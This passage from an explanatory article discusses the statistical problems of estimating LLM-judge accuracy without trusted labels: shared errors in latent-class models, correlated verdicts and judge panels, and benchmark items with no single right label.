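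For a benchmark, the two populations could be claims from a strong model and claims from a weak one. The share of true claims needs to differ widely between them. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, warn that the method can perform very poorly when the shares are similar. The judge's error rates also have to be the same for both models, and Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen showed that this assumption can fail badly.

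### How shared errors defeat the method

Hui and Walter considered it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their own example used two skin tests. Their model has six unknowns and is fitted to six proportions, so it fits such data almost automatically, and a good fit doesn't show that the errors were independent.

Suppose a judge and a key are each wrong on 10% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and half of each one's mistakes are shared. Each is then wrong alone on 5% of the claims. If their errors were independent, two raters with the same error rate e would each be wrong alone on e(1 − e) of the claims. Setting e(1 − e) = 0.05 gives e = 5.3%, so the method estimates that both are 94.7% accurate when both are 90% accurate. This wrong answer fits every group of claims perfectly, so adding a third or a tenth group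 wouldn't expose it.

Adding a third rater doesn't necessarily show whether the judge or the label is wrong. Walter and Irwig describe three radiologists who looked for a lung condition in the chest X-rays of 1,692 men. A statistical model estimated that the second radiologist missed 36% of true cases and the others 24% and 25%. But Walter and Irwig point out that the data could also be explained by the first and third radiologists sharing errors. The same problem could arise if the first and third raters were similar language models and the second were a human answer key. If the two language models always gave the same verdict, the statistical method would treat that verdict as the truth and count every disagreement as an error in the key.

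Medical statisticians have built latent-class models that allow for shared errors. Lewis and Torgerson explain that each added covariance term uses up one of the independent proportions, so it requires more tests or more populations. Analysts also need to know which tests share errors, and *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* says this knowledge should ideally come from how the tests work. Benchmark builders seldom have such knowledge about language models. Hard questions can also cause shared errors by misleading every judge, just as, according to the same paper, every medical test may do worse on mild cases.

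### Ten verdicts from one model

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested latent-class models on language-model judges. Seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged whether responses to 250 reasoning questions were correct. Each gave ten verdicts per response under each of three prompts, one of which withheld the reference answer. Zhang and Martinez then compared the latent-class estimates with human labels that the latent-class models had not used.

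Repeated verdicts from one model turned out to be strongly correlated. If n verdicts have an average correlation ρ, they carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On the easier set of questions, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. More verdicts would hardly help, since the formula can never exceed 1/ρ.

The standard model assumes independence, so it treated this consistency as accuracy. Its 95% intervals for the false-acceptance rate excluded the true rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set. It also underestimated the sum of the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates every time, typically by 31 points.

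Zhang and Martinez added a parameter for the correlation, which in practice requires at least five verdicts per item. On the easier set, the new intervals contained the true false-acceptance rate in 19 of 21 cases. However, they were 53 points wide on average, compared with four points before, so much of the improvement comes from widening the intervals to reflect how little information the verdicts provide. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, the repaired model still underestimated a total error rate of 25 points by about 19.

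The quality of the judge mattered more. The repaired model's estimate of the share of correct responses was off by an average of 2.7 points where J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was above 0.8, and by 33.5 points where J was below 0.2. On the harder set, all seven judges accepted wrong responses at least as often as right ones when they didn't have the reference answer. A latent-class model without labels can't detect this, because swapping right and wrong in any solution gives another that fits the data equally well, and the analyst has to choose between the two by assuming that the judge is better than chance.

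Trusted human labels for 10% of the items cut the average error in the estimated share of correct responses from 12.2 to 2.7 points where J was above zero. Zhang and Martinez chose the labelled items to match the overall mix of right and wrong responses, and they note that a random sample would help somewhat less. The labels did not help identify which of the other responses were correct.

### How much a panel of judges adds

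Using different models is better than asking one model repeatedly, but the gain is small. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges. By the formula above, that makes the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of those 51 items may be mislabeled, since "wrong" here means different from the human label.

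In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) enlarged the panel to 32 judges and had them label 1,000 items from each of three language tasks. In two of the tasks, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose which of two explanations fits better. Each item already had labels from 100 people, so Li and colleagues could compare the panel with the whole spread of human answers as well as with the most common one.

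The second comparison uses the squared distance between the panel's split of votes and the human split. The panel is equivalent to m people if m randomly chosen people would have the same expected squared distance. Suppose people divide 60 to 40 on an item and all 32 judges choose the majority answer. The panel's squared distance is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The expected squared distance for m random people is (1 − 0.6² − 0.4²)/m = 0.48/m, which equals 0.32 when m = 1.5, so on this item the panel is equivalent to 1.5 people.

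| Task | Independent votes, by the most common label | People, by the spread of labels | People, with unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI-m | 1.97 | 2.30 | 2.39 |
| SNLI | 2.23 | 3.75 | 3.99 |
| αNLI | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.66 |

The last column is extrapolated on the assumption that any further judges would resemble the first 32. On a different task, rating whether online comments are toxic, another panel of 32 was equivalent to only 1.5 people.

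Choosing the panel's members carefully helps more than adding members. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with weaker but less similar models. The panel's diversity, on a related scale, rose by between 25% and 56%, and its majority vote became 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. They chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items.

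### Items with no single right label

The accuracy estimates above all assume that each item has one true label, but nearly half of the 344 items that Seo and colleagues inspected had no clear label. In 38% of the ambiguous items, the main problem was missing or indirect context in the document, and in 30% it was wording with more than one meaning. Another 20% depended on outside knowledge, such as knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" both refer to Manchester United. In 10%, the question was how exact a number had to be, for example whether "1000.3" supports "1000".

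Scores on ambiguous items mean little. OpenAI's o1 scored 9.4 out of 100 on the ambiguous set and 85.4 on the clear one, while a much smaller model scored 13.5 on the ambiguous set. Guessing would give around 50. Seo and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks have different conventions for labelling unclear cases. The selection of items must also have lowered the scores, because an item could enter the ambiguous set only if at least one of four models had contradicted its label, and o1 probably judges such items much as those models do.

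Forcing a single label on a claim can also hide a real conflict in the evidence. *AmbiFC* (2021) collects claims based on people's search queries, and some of these claims have evidence on both sides. A model given the right passages for claims labelled "refuted" called 16% of the claims "supported" when the evidence all pointed one way, and 41% when some passages supported the claim and others refuted it. Scoring against a single label counts many of these verdicts as judge errors, although part of the evidence supports them.

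Disagreement is information about an item only if the people who disagree are competent and have seen the same evidence. If one expert dates the Veltham Bridge to 1931 because they misread a plaque and another dates it to 1934, comparing sources will settle the dispute. But if one answers 1934, when the bridge opened to trains, and the other answers 1936, when it opened to cars, they can know all the same facts and still disagree, because the question doesn't specify which opening it means.

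Builders can repair that item by asking about trains, or accept either year. Seo and colleagues, like Vendrow and colleagues, removed such items. This makes scores easier to interpret but leaves only clear cases in the test, while a judge in everyday use will also have to grade unclear ones. Keeping the full spread of human labels, as in Li and colleagues' study, suits questions about how readers understand a sentence, because readers are the standard there. It works poorly for questions of fact, because if 40 out of 100 people believe the wrong date, their votes show how common the mistake is but don't make the date uncertain.

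A latent-class model cannot represent such items, because it sorts everything into "true" or "false". Human reviewers can have a third option, "no single right label". In the 300-claim review above, suppose the experts choose it for 30 of the 100 disagreements and eight of the 200 agreements. Weighted by each group's share of the benchmark, that is 7.6% of all claims. Suppose they also find the judge right on 42 of the disagreements and 182 of the agreements. Its accuracy is then 91.1% on the claims that have a single right label. Over the whole benchmark, its accuracy would be 84.1% if it were marked wrong on every ambiguous claim and 91.8% if it were marked right on every one.
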